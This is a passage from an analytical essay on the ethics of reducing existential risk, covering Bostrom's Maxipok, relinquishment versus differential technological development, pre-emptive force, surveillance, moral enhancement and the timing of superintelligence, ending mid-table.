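Anyone who accepts the duty has to weigh it against other aims. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule for this called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offers the same idea in the FAQ without the name, and describes an acceptable outcome there as one in which humanity realises its potential reasonably broadly.

Maxipok sounds like maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, but the two lead to very different choices. Bostrom points out that we can never rule out extinction, since a change in the structure of empty space might have begun in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us tomorrow. Extinction is therefore the worst case whatever we do, so under maximin we would choose whatever is best if the end is near. Bostrom jokes that we should then all "start partying as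 if there were no tomorrow", and he rejects this advice because we might survive. Under Maxipok, we would instead choose the action that makes disaster least likely, regardless of which okay outcome we get.

Bostrom calls Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, because there are clearly moral aims besides preventing a terminal disaster. The Future of Humanity Institute applies it only to actions motivated by impersonal concern for humanity, which leaves room for promises and family ties. The institute also argues for prioritizing existential risk reduction only when it can be done by "deontologically permissible methods", meaning those that break no moral constraints.

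The rule is meant to help people set priorities. Bostrom worries that they waste their efforts on "feel-good projects", and that work on existential risk has little appeal because no one has yet suffered from these disasters. He would like society to give more credit to people who do this work. He has a point, but without visible victims, people working to prevent extinction may never find out whether their work did any good, so they too can easily feel good about work that achieves nothing.

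MacAskill and Assadi (2026) challenge the rule itself in *Beyond Existential Risk*, arguing that people who care about the long-term future should not always try to minimise existential risk. In their example, small terrorist groups have acquired the means to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would also entrench some authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted.

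Let *P₀* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if we do nothing, and *K₀* the average value of the future if we avoid it. Let *P₁* and *K₁* be the same quantities if we act. If catastrophe has a value of zero, the gain from acting is

(*P₁* − *P₀*) × *K₀* + *P₁* × (*K₁* − *K₀*)

The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of making the surviving future better. If a future without the world government is worth 100, the gain from setting one up is

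(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4

A follower of Maxipok would set it up anyway, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe.

Such cases would hardly matter if the future were almost certain to be either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and examine three defences of it. They attribute one to Bostrom, who suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might make sure never to find out.

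Someone could also argue that value has an upper limit, which any good future would nearly reach. But badness does not seem to have a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly about ten times as bad. If so, even a minuscule chance of a vast hell could make humanity's survival bad on average, and promoting extinction would then be better than following Maxipok.

The last defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than the likely alternatives that every other future is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they note that different groups might divide the resources of space between them. If the group with the best values controlled 30%, the future would achieve roughly 30% of its possible value, an outcome between worthless and ideal.

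MacAskill and Assadi reject a remaining defence of maxipok, that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. Advanced AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely, they argue, and the first settlers of a star system might be able to hold it against any attacker. They think the lock-in of some values or institutions this century is at least as likely as human extinction. MacAskill had already argued in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) that if we merely survive, we will probably get a small fraction of what the future could offer. Besides reducing existential risk, he and Assadi want altruists to work on issues such as the rights of digital minds and the governance of space, and to delay irreversible decisions.

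A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a heuristic cannot be true or false, and that only a stronger claim could be false, such as that nearly everyone who impartially judges actions by their consequences should make Maxipok their guide. This is fair to what Bostrom wrote, but a rule of thumb can still be a bad one. World government is a plausible test of this rule, because Bostrom suggests that a singleton may be the only remedy for some existential risks.

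People with different ideals can at least follow maxipok together. They will rarely agree on whether a constitution makes the future 5% better or worse, but most of them want to avoid extinction, and avoiding it is a public good that needs many contributors. The rule is therefore useful for decisions that barely affect who will govern the future, such as whether to fund vaccines, but it is a poor guide to designing permanent institutions.

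### How much the duty can demand

If the duty rests on beneficence, the worked case makes it alarmingly demanding. After the first $1,000, the next $1,000 also does eighty times as much good as it costs, and the $1,000 after that may too. Someone who must always do the most good must therefore continue until she is poor or further efforts become much less effective.

Shulman and Thornley describe what governments might do if they treated the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. They could pay researchers large salaries to stay out of slightly risky fields, and build underground colonies whose residents would never rejoin the rest of the world. They would pay for this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could keep up such a policy. They propose that governments instead fund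 whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, so that citizens would rarely pay much more than their own safety is worth to them. They expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as the stronger policy would. Governments would fund projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, only as far as people now alive were willing to pay for them.

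That is a sensible limit for governments, which spend other people's money, but it doesn't help individuals decide how much of their own to give. In practice, transhumanists have asked for very little. The FAQ's duty is only to "promote efforts", and the Future of Humanity Institute suggests linking to its website, translating papers or, for most people, donating money. These requests might take only an afternoon, although the argument behind them could justify almost any sacrifice. Asking for so little makes more sense if ordinary people owe only a fair share. An engineer working on something dangerous has a stricter duty, which may require her to give up the project.

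### People who are suffering now

Even a modest duty to reduce existential risk could take money away from people in urgent need. The Future of Humanity Institute calls the FAQ's advice to address both "the easy answer" and says it may be correct, but admits that the underlying moral question is unsettled.

If we count only people alive now, the worked case costs $125,000 on average for each life it saves. Thorstad's figure for the best work in global health, about $100 per year of life, comes to $4,000 for someone with forty years left to live. Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, which would save five million people worldwide at $80,000 each. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate, and that would reduce the cost to $16,000 each. Either cost is well worth paying for a government that values a life at millions of dollars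 when it regulates roads. But a donor who cares equally about everyone alive would still do more good through global health, unless the best parts of the programme are several times as cost-effective as the whole.

Counting future lives could reverse this ranking, though some critics doubt that it does. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a chapter that accepts that most good lives lie in the far future and that each adds equally to the world's value. The chapter still disputes that preventing extinction is uniquely cost-effective. It groups extinction prevention with bed nets, as measures that work mainly by changing how many people or years of life there are. A child saved by a bed net may have descendants too, but they would make little difference to the far future if the population later returned to the size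 it would have had anyway.

The Future of Humanity Institute notes that ordinary philanthropy probably changes existential risk indirectly, for example by making war less likely or speeding up technology. Some of these effects would reduce the risk and others would increase it, so a donor can't assume that helping the poor also makes humanity safer.

People who compare individual claims one at a time, as contractualists do, may reject the calculation altogether. The $80,000 in the worked case is the sum of eight billion benefits worth a thousandth of a cent each, so each person has a far weaker claim to the donor's money than a child with malaria does. The gap narrows when many donors act together, because a billion such efforts would lower everyone's risk of death by one in a thousand. People would pay for that benefit, but their claim to it is still much weaker than that of a child who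 will otherwise die this week.

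## What the duty requires: bans, order of development, force and human enhancement

People who accept a duty to reduce existential risk still have to decide what to do about the technologies that create it. The simplest policy is to stop developing them. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called this relinquishment and argued for it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Wired published in April 2000.

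### Joy's case for relinquishment

Like Bostrom, Joy worries that the new technologies may copy themselves and don't require rare materials or large facilities. In his 1999 talk *technology and humanity reach crossroads*, which he later expanded into the article, he warned that small groups would probably be able to use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" (quoted in Dixon, 2000, *Manifest Technology*).

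Restraint has to come before the dangerous knowledge exists, because once an idea exists, anyone can copy it and nobody can withdraw it. Joy regretted that scientists had begun the Pugwash conferences on arms control about fifteen years too late, and he thought an arms race over the new technologies would be very hard to end once it had started.

All this could equally be a reason to build defences. Joy rejected that option because he thought the technologies were too powerful for adequate shields to be built in time. He concluded that people should limit their pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge". He and the transhumanists disagree mostly about whether defences can be built in time. Bostrom also expects attack to be easier than defence at first, but he thinks people can do something about that period.

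### The replies

Bostrom collects several replies to Joy in the FAQ. A worldwide ban is unrealistic, and the technologies have enormous potential benefits. The poorest people may be willing to accept more risk for developments that could improve their lives. A ban might even increase the danger, because it would delay protective technologies and weaken those who obeyed it relative to less scrupulous groups that did not.

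Other critics of Joy were blunter. Max More called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that coercive enforcement would turn into a "frightening dystopia" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on a website of Ray Kurzweil's writings. Kurzweil was the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy. He argued in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, in MIT Technology Review, that giving up broad fields of technology would drive them underground, where the least responsible people would continue the work without ethics or regulation.

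The point about enforcement is correct but proves less than it seems to. Suppose that twenty laboratories could build a self-copying weapon and that each has a 10% chance of releasing it in the next decade. The chance of at least one release is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If a ban stops nineteen of the twenty laboratories, the chance of a release within a decade falls to 10%. Even if the laboratory that defies the ban is five times as reckless as the others, the chance is 50%. These figures are invented, but they show that a leaky ban can be much better than none. However, the ban also has to hold in every later decade. At 10% per decade, the chance of a release within a century is about 65%. A leaky ban therefore mainly delays a release, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime.

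Bostrom writes in his 2002 paper that imperfect rules may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do little damage, but that a single breach could be terminal with replicators that survive in the wild.

### Technologies that governments have restrained

Joy saw a hopeful precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in which most of the world's governments agreed to give up biological weapons and destroy their stocks. The Los Angeles Times column *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle* called the treaty "a thin reed" for his argument. Iraq and the Soviet Union had ignored it. The treaty also permits defensive research, nearly all of which is the same as research on biological attack.

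Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, takes Joy's fears seriously but considers relinquishment impractical. He points out that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no means of investigation or enforcement. Negotiators spent the 1990s trying to add spot inspections, but the effort failed in 2001 when the United States objected that inspectors might expose the trade secrets of biotechnology firms and its own defensive research. Hughes mistakenly writes that the United States withdrew from the Convention. It rejected the draft inspection protocol but remained a party.

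This history supports two of the replies to Joy, because governments could not enforce the ban and the Soviet Union gained an advantage over countries that obeyed it. But the Convention did not stop anyone from developing vaccines, so it does not support the reply that a ban delays defences. That reply is a good objection to relinquishing a whole field of research, but a much weaker objection to forbidding a particular use.

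The Convention was also an easier case than Joy's proposal. Armies had other weapons, and no large civilian industry depended on making germs for war. By contrast, the same tools of biotechnology and AI that worry Joy are worth a great deal to people with peaceful aims. The prospects for restraint depend on what people would have to give up, whether inspectors can detect cheating, and how much harm one cheat could do:

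| Technology | Cost of stopping | Can inspectors detect it? | Could one breach be terminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Low, once substitutes exist | Usually | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Loss of military power | Often, because they need large plants | Probably not |
| Biological weapons | Modest, since armies have alternatives | Rarely | Only with a far worse pathogen than any now known |
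| Mirror bacteria | Some possible medical uses | Rarely | Perhaps |
| Free-living assemblers | Low, if factories can do the same work | Unknown | Yes, without defences |
| Advanced AI | Very high | Large data centres, but not copied models | Perhaps |

Mirror bacteria are the best case for Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies. Scientists who had once hoped to make them called for a halt when success was still at least a decade away, and hardly any industry stood to lose money. Advanced AI is the hardest case for the proposal, because stopping is costly and a single breach of a ban might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

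Joy and Kurzweil later moved closer together. Kurzweil accepted in Communications of the ACM that relinquishment "at the right level" is part of a responsible policy, but he did not support relinquishing entire fields. In 2005 they jointly criticised scientists for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication* quotes their call for international agreements to limit such publications and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. Withholding dangerous information while speeding up work on defences is close to what Bostrom had proposed in place of a ban.

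### Differential technological development

Bostrom's alternative is "differential technological development". He argues that people can rarely prevent a feasible and profitable technology from ever arriving but can influence how soon it arrives, so they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

The aim is to shorten the period in which people can attack but not yet defend. Suppose that dangerous replicators would arrive in year 20 and a good defence in year 30, which leaves ten dangerous years. A ban that delays both by a decade postpones those ten years without shortening them. If it delays open research on the defence by ten years but a secret weapons programme by only five, the dangerous period grows to fifteen years. The law professor Glenn Reynolds warned of this in Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech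 "Relinquishment"*, where he wrote that Joy's limits might lengthen "the window of vulnerability". A policy that delays the weapon by five years and brings the defence forward by four leaves only one dangerous year. If each undefended year carries a 2% risk of disaster, the total risk is about 18% with no policy, 26% with the ban that mainly delays the defence, and 2% with the policy that speeds the defence up.

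In the FAQ, Bostrom applies the idea to each of the three technologies:

- For nanotechnology, defences such as a nanotech immune system should be in place before many independent powers can build offensive weapons.
- For biotechnology, people should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons and the means of using them for as long as possible.
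- For artificial intelligence, once capabilities approach or surpass those of humans, people should promote friendly AI and prevent unfriendly or unreliable systems.

The first two pieces of advice describe sequences, because a vaccine and a virus are different things and one can come before the other. Friendliness, however, is a property that developers want the powerful AI system itself to have, so researchers need to understand how to produce it before they build the system. Bostrom's advice to begin when AI approaches human ability leaves very little time for this. An engineer who followed it literally would have done nothing about AI safety for most of the past two decades and would now be trying to catch up.

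Bostrom allows for bans where people can verify compliance, and notes that better surveillance could make more bans verifiable. If a technology has decisive military uses and nobody can verify a ban, he wants "countries we regard as responsible" to develop it faster than potential enemies. This advice is dangerous when more than one country follows it. Each government will probably regard itself as responsible and its rival as a threat, and both will then hurry to build the weapon that everyone was supposed to delay.

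### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom argues that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could advise people on policy and help them build defences against replicators sooner. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Since people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what", he thinks they should face them early and have its help with the other dangers.

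Let *s* be the risk of disaster from creating superintelligence, *n* the risk from nanotechnology without its help, and *n′* the smaller risk with its help. The chance of surviving both is

(1 − *s*)(1 − *n′*) if superintelligence comes first, and

(1 − *n*)(1 − *s*) if nanotechnology comes first.

With *s* at 20%, *n* at 10% and *n′* at 1%, the chance of survival is 79% if superintelligence comes first and 72% if nanotechnology does. Which order is safer doesn't depend on *s*, because people run that risk in either case. But this assumes that *s* is the same whenever superintelligence arrives. If the extra years let researchers halve it to 10%, putting nanotechnology first would be slightly better, with an 81% chance of survival.

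Bostrom mentions a possible exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload human minds, so it might be better to develop it first if uploads are a safer route to superintelligence than AI is.

The argument still works as a comparison between two orders of development, but it has lost most of its practical use. Nobody has built an assembler, while AI has advanced quickly, so superintelligence will probably come first without any special effort. There is little reason to hurry AI to get ahead of a technology that has barely developed, and haste would probably increase *s*. If a superintelligence soon led to assemblers, as Bostrom expects, people would face the dangers of nanotechnology before they had much evidence that they could trust the system advising them.

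The same reasoning is stronger for biotechnology, because people already face the risk of engineered pathogens and will keep facing it while they wait for better help. But an AI system may become good enough to help a weapons programme well before it can design a worldwide defence, and Bostrom's comparison covers only the finished superintelligence, not these intermediate stages.

### Protective technologies that also help attackers

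In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues generalised Bostrom's suggestion in *Differential Technology Development*. They consider three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology makes the risky technology less likely to cause harm. A defensive technology protects society from it, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides similar benefits at lower risk, as low-emission energy does when it replaces coal. This classification makes better sense of Bostrom's advice about AI, since friendliness is a safety technology rather than a separate defence. It also fits Drexler's later work on nanotechnology, in which factories that cannot survive in the wild are a substitute for free-living replicators.

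Sandbrink and colleagues admit that the principle depends on people being able to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. They think both are sometimes possible, and that the principle can help even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. Climate policy is an encouraging example, but governments already knew how coal caused harm when they started subsidising clean energy. They would have to promote defences against an unprecedented pathogen on much weaker evidence.

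Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier, from clean indoor air and vaccines to secure software and tools for checking information. His distinctive concern is that protection should not depend on giving a central authority more power. This makes his version more attractive than Bostrom's to libertarian transhumanists, who want protection from governments as well as terrorists. He found superintelligence harder to fit into the scheme, and suggested that people might eventually need to merge more closely with their machines.

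All these proposals face the objection that many technologies serve both attack and defence. Research on how a virus evades the immune system may help someone design a vaccine or a worse virus. Software that finds security flaws can be used to secure a computer or to break into it. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor, who might immunise his own soldiers before releasing the disease.

In 2002 Bostrom answered that a development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security. It may still be worth having for other reasons, such as protection against natural disease. But equal help can leave people worse off when attackers need only one success and defenders have to stop every attempt. A better test is whether an attacker would gain much from the technology. Office air filters, protective masks and reliable infection tests would help him very little, but a catalogue of dangerous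 mutations could help him a great deal, even one meant for vaccine designers. The objection therefore rules out speeding up "biodefence" in general, but leaves a shorter list of clearly protective technologies.

### Force as a last resort

In 2002 Bostrom also considered what to do if a country refused to cooperate. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built the first assembler and that other laboratories would soon have theirs. Designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, and the replicators were much easier to make than an immune system against them. Bostrom thought that somebody would eventually release a replicator that destroyed the biosphere, unless people stopped assemblers from spreading until defences were ready.

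Bostrom proposes that countries agree to limit the uses of assemblers temporarily and accept thorough monitoring, without banning assemblers outright. They would first try to persuade and pressure any country that refused. If this failed, a powerful country or coalition would have to use or threaten force, even against a government that had not attacked anyone. He calls this "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". The intervention should be no greater than necessary, and it may be right to compensate the country's people, since many of them will bear little or no blame for their leaders' decisions. He wants the public to discuss such cases in advance because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen a danger, and by then it might be too late.

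It is hard to disagree with Bostrom about the case he describes. If inaction would very probably kill everyone, respect for national borders can't be an absolute rule. But it is hard to know when a real case resembles his. He stipulates that disaster is highly probable, that persuasion has failed and that force would work. A government considering war will have to judge these things from secret and incomplete evidence, and may have other motives for attacking.

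The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a warning. The United States and its allies justified it partly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but found no stockpiles. Hughes calls the invasion disastrous and argues that weak international inspection contributed to the case for war. Inspectors with guaranteed access and real authority could make force less necessary and show when an accusation is false. Bostrom's policy therefore depends on institutions that did not exist when he proposed it.

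A doctrine of pre-emption may also create the crisis instability that Bostrom fears. A country that expects a strike has reason to hide its laboratories, hurry its work or attack first. If it has nuclear weapons, a strike meant to prevent one existential disaster could start another. These dangers limit the principle's use to cases in which the evidence is very strong and the target can't retaliate on a vast scale, but they don't refute it.

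### Surveillance and world government

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extends this reasoning from governments to everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, but this may be luck. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon by passing electricity through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Banning glass, metal and electricity would have been impossible, and a few people in any large population would want to use the weapon.

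Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He considers two main remedies, which are preventive policing to deal with individuals and global governance to deal with states that might start a devastating war or refuse to contribute their share to safety measures.

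To show how far preventive policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Computers interpret the recordings, and officials look at anything suspicious. He argues only that the possibility of a black ball gives people some reason to develop the capacity for such measures, not that they should build this system now. He also discusses the danger that a tyrant would take it over.

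Even a very accurate system would flag mostly innocent people when the crime is rare. If one person in a million is planning a catastrophe, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. A system that identified all of them but also flagged one in every thousand innocent people would flag eight million innocent people. Officials would have to investigate a thousand others for each plotter, and they would need the power to enter homes and laboratories to do it.

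This is in tension with the rest of transhumanism. In the FAQ, Bostrom says that transhumanists value "the ability and right of individuals to plan and choose their own lives", and the current Declaration favours wide personal choice about whether and how to use enhancement. The positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a right to alter one's own memory or lifespan does not include a right to make a plague that could kill everyone else. But officials looking for such a plague will also see what people do with their own bodies, and a government that disapproves of those choices could then easily punish people for them.

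Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, accept that reducing existential risk seems to require strong global surveillance and coordination, both of which reduce freedom. They regard freedom as essential to being human, so a regime that takes it away already inflicts some existential harm. They warn against a "survival at any cost" bias. They also expect a future totalitarian regime to be more stable than past ones, partly because of technologies that transhumanists welcome. For example, a regime whose dictator never aged would avoid a struggle over succession.

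Bostrom can agree that permanent tyranny is an existential disaster, so the question is whether it is a greater danger than the one surveillance would prevent. In the 2019 paper, "devastation" begins at the death of 15% of the world's population or a comparable economic collapse, and humanity could recover from a disaster of that size. Anyone following maxipok should therefore refuse to prevent it by accepting an equal chance of permanent tyranny. The case for extreme surveillance is strong only if the black ball would probably kill everyone or make recovery impossible.

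In a note to his 2002 paper, Bostrom suggested another safeguard, the two-way transparency proposed by the writer David Brin, in which everybody can watch the agencies that watch them. This would help to expose abuses, but it would not give citizens the same power as the police to act on what they saw.

Hughes makes a more modest proposal for international agencies that can verify whether countries carry out their agreements, with serious sanctions for those that do not. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a partial model, since it monitors civilian nuclear power and investigates attempts to use it as cover for weapons. Hughes admits that governments have shown little willingness to create a force that could enforce world law. For AI, such an agency could at least inspect the largest data centres without watching anyone at home. It would be much less effective against someone with a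 small biological laboratory, the kind of person Bostrom's panopticon is meant to catch.

### Enhancing people's morality

Transhumanists suggest that if human beings are too aggressive or short-sighted to handle powerful technology, technology might make them less so. Few other people would propose this remedy.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu developed this idea in a 2008 paper and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care about those close to them and about the near future but are poorly equipped to deal with distant strangers and slow global problems. Science keeps increasing the number of people who could cause "ultimate harm", an event that would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Making people cleverer would speed this up. They therefore want research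 into biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and a sense of justice, alongside ordinary moral education.

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu thought that safe and effective moral enhancement should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who needed it most would be least inclined to take it. They later stopped taking a firm position on compulsion, as Rakić and Ćirković note, but they also discussed an imaginary "god machine" that removes a person's wish to do something immoral as soon as it forms.

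The philosopher John Harris objects that moral enhancement of this kind would take away people's freedom. He thinks cognitive enhancement is enough, because people who understand more will make better moral decisions. Rakić replies that people can understand that a prejudice is wrong without being motivated to give it up. This is a good reply, because many of the people who might misuse biotechnology will understand what they are doing.

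Rakić and Ćirković agree with Harris about compulsion. They would call the god machine a "police machine", because someone would have to decide which wishes it removes, and even an elected government would be controlling what its citizens could want. They instead propose voluntary moral enhancement, intended to help people take a longer view when they make decisions and respect each other's liberty. They present this as an alternative to both extinction and totalitarian rule.

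A voluntary programme faces the difficulty that Persson and Savulescu identified. Suppose 1,000 people would use a doomsday weapon if they had one. If 90% of the population accepted enhancement but only 5% of these people did, 950 of them would remain unenhanced. If one person could use the weapon alone, the programme would have done almost nothing to reduce the risk. A compulsory programme could do better only if it reached nearly everyone in every country, so it would need the same worldwide enforcement that made Joy's ban look unrealistic.

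Voluntary enhancement looks more useful against dangers that don't come from a few malicious people. If most voters and officials cared more about the future, they would spend more on vaccines and try harder to avoid arms races, even if some people refused enhancement. Moral enhancement could therefore reduce the free-rider problem that Bostrom describes in the FAQ, but it would not make a lone psychopath less dangerous.

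Rakić and Ćirković have the more ambitious goal of creating "post-persons", whose moral status would be higher than ours because they would reliably do what they believe to be right. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks this is too risky. People already sacrifice animals for human benefit, so post-persons might think it permissible to sacrifice us. Rakić and Ćirković reply that morally superior beings would probably feel some obligation to their creators. They add that if post-persons did decide to destroy us, the decision would be justified, because post-persons by definition make better moral judgements than we do.

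This last argument should worry anyone who wanted moral enhancement as protection against extinction, but it has gaps. Someone who usually judges better than I do can still be wrong in a particular case, and this would be an unusually bad case to defer on. Defining enhanced beings as morally superior also doesn't show that the beings a laboratory has actually produced are superior. If they said that humanity should die, many people would reasonably take that as evidence that the enhancement had failed.

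### Genetic enhancement and a successor species

Genetic enhancement could also end the human species without anyone intending harm. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) explains that heritable changes might accumulate until enhanced and unenhanced people could no longer have children together. The enhanced population would then be a new species, and *Homo sapiens* might eventually disappear.

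Rueda asks whether transhumanists would have a duty to bring this about. Savulescu has argued that parents having a child should choose the one with the best prospects. Extended to humanity as a whole, the principle seems to require people to create the best possible successors. An impartial utilitarian might then conclude, as Shiller does about artificial minds, that we should let beings with better lives replace us.

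He rejects this duty for three reasons. First, many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably coexist, perhaps violently. Second, the programme would place a heavy burden on present generations for the sake of posthumans who might never exist, for example if an asteroid struck halfway through. Third, we don't know what posthumans would value. Transhumanists compare our view of posthuman life to a chimpanzee's view of ours, so they are poorly qualified to design that life for someone else.

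The prospect of conflict matters most for existential risk, because a war between two species with advanced weapons could be an existential disaster even if a peaceful succession would not be. Rueda's objections apply mainly to radical, large-scale genetic change. They do not rule out a modest treatment that makes people somewhat less violent, although he warns that a long series of moderate changes might still produce a new species.

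### Whether enhancement would come in time

In the FAQ, Bostrom estimates that genetic changes to eggs, sperm or embryos would need at least forty or fifty years to have much effect on the world. Scientists would have to develop and test the methods, parents to use them widely, and the children to grow up. A programme that began in 2026 would make little difference before about 2066. Bostrom expected the gravest existential risks in the decades after 2003, so these changes may come too late to prevent them.

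Drugs or treatments for adults could work sooner than inherited enhancement. Bostrom thinks that nanomedicine, artificial intelligence, uploading and gene therapy for adults will probably overtake it. But most of these depend on the technologies that enhancement was supposed to make people wise enough to handle. Rakić and Ćirković concede that nobody can yet tell when their goals will be achievable, and present these goals as a direction for research.

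Enhancement is also open to abuse. Bostrom acknowledges that greater intelligence can make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions, but he still thinks it worth promoting on balance. Moral enhancement could make people more obedient as well as more cooperative, and a dictator would have strong reason to call loyalty a virtue and impose treatments that increase it. Rakić and Ćirković fear that regimes will use new forms of neurosurgery to control opponents, and they warn that the longer a mechanism of repression exists, the more likely someone is to use it disastrously. This counts most heavily against compulsory programmes, because they require governments to build the mechanism in advance.

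The delay matters less for some risks than for others. Rakić and Ćirković point out that nuclear proliferation and climate change could still do immense harm long after moral enhancement became available. Starting the research early might help people facing those dangers in the twenty-second century, but it will not help engineers now deciding how to build a more powerful AI system.

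## The conflict between safety and speed

Transhumanists have a strong reason to want technology to advance quickly. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom calls global security nonnegotiable, but he also argues for moving "as quickly as possible" because, ideally, everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman. He would not be satisfied if only a tiny elite had that opportunity, or if posthumans were simply added to a population without it. He argues for wide access on grounds of fairness and solidarity, and also of self-interest, since it improves each supporter's own prospects. About 150,000 people die every day without having had access to the technologies he hopes for.

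The conflict comes from the requirement that people now alive share in posthuman life, because some of them die every day. Someone who only wanted posthuman life to exist eventually could wait thousands of years for it.

Bostrom says that wide access favours speed "other things being equal", which seems to put safety first. He also says that people must avoid an existential catastrophe "at any cost". Taken literally, this would mean accepting any number of deaths from delay for the slightest gain in safety. But elsewhere he asks only that people avoid "unacceptable existential risks", which implies that some risks are acceptable. He does not say how large an acceptable risk may be.

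### What a year's delay costs

At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay costs about 55 million lives, or 0.67% of 8.2 billion people. Suppose that superintelligence would end involuntary death if it succeeded and kill everyone if it failed, and that the chance of success is now 80%. Let *x* be the amount by which a year of safety work would raise that chance. Waiting saves more of the people now alive if

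(1 − 0.0067) × (0.8 + *x*) > 0.8

so *x* must be more than about 0.0054, or 0.54 percentage points. The year's work would have to reduce the risk of failure from 20% to 19.46%.

That is a small gain to require of a one-year delay, but longer delays require larger gains. At the same death rate, a ten-year delay would have to raise the chance of success by about 5.5 percentage points. A delay of more than 33 years would not be worthwhile even if it made success certain, because over a fifth of the people now alive would have died in the meantime. The required gain is smaller if the initial chance of success is lower. If that chance is 50%, a one-year delay needs to add only 0.34 points, because those who die waiting had less chance of being saved anyway.

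The sum counts a child killed by a failed superintelligence the same as a ninety-year-old who dies of heart disease during the delay, although the child loses far more ordinary life. It also assumes that success would end all involuntary death. If success would add only a few decades, people would have less reason to gamble the decades they already expect. The sum also leaves out wars and plagues that might kill people during the delay, which would favor speed.

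Above all, it leaves out future generations. Suppose that *F* more people would live if superintelligence succeeded and none if it failed, and that each counts as much as a person now alive. The improvement needed to justify a year's delay is then

0.8 × 55 million / (8.145 billion + *F*)

If *F* is 100 billion, roughly the number of people born so far, the improvement needed falls from 0.54 to 0.04 percentage points. If *F* is 10¹⁶, Bostrom's 2013 figure for lives on Earth, the improvement needed is less than a millionth of a percentage point, so almost any useful safety work would justify the delay.

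### Bostrom's 2026 paper

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out the same trade-off in much more detail, counting only the interests of existing people. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching now is better than never launching as long as

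(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but the result depends on radical life extension. If superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

The choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety improves. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before launch, *m₁* the rate afterwards, *p₀* the present risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best waiting time is

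*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

or zero if this is negative. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted online includes these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
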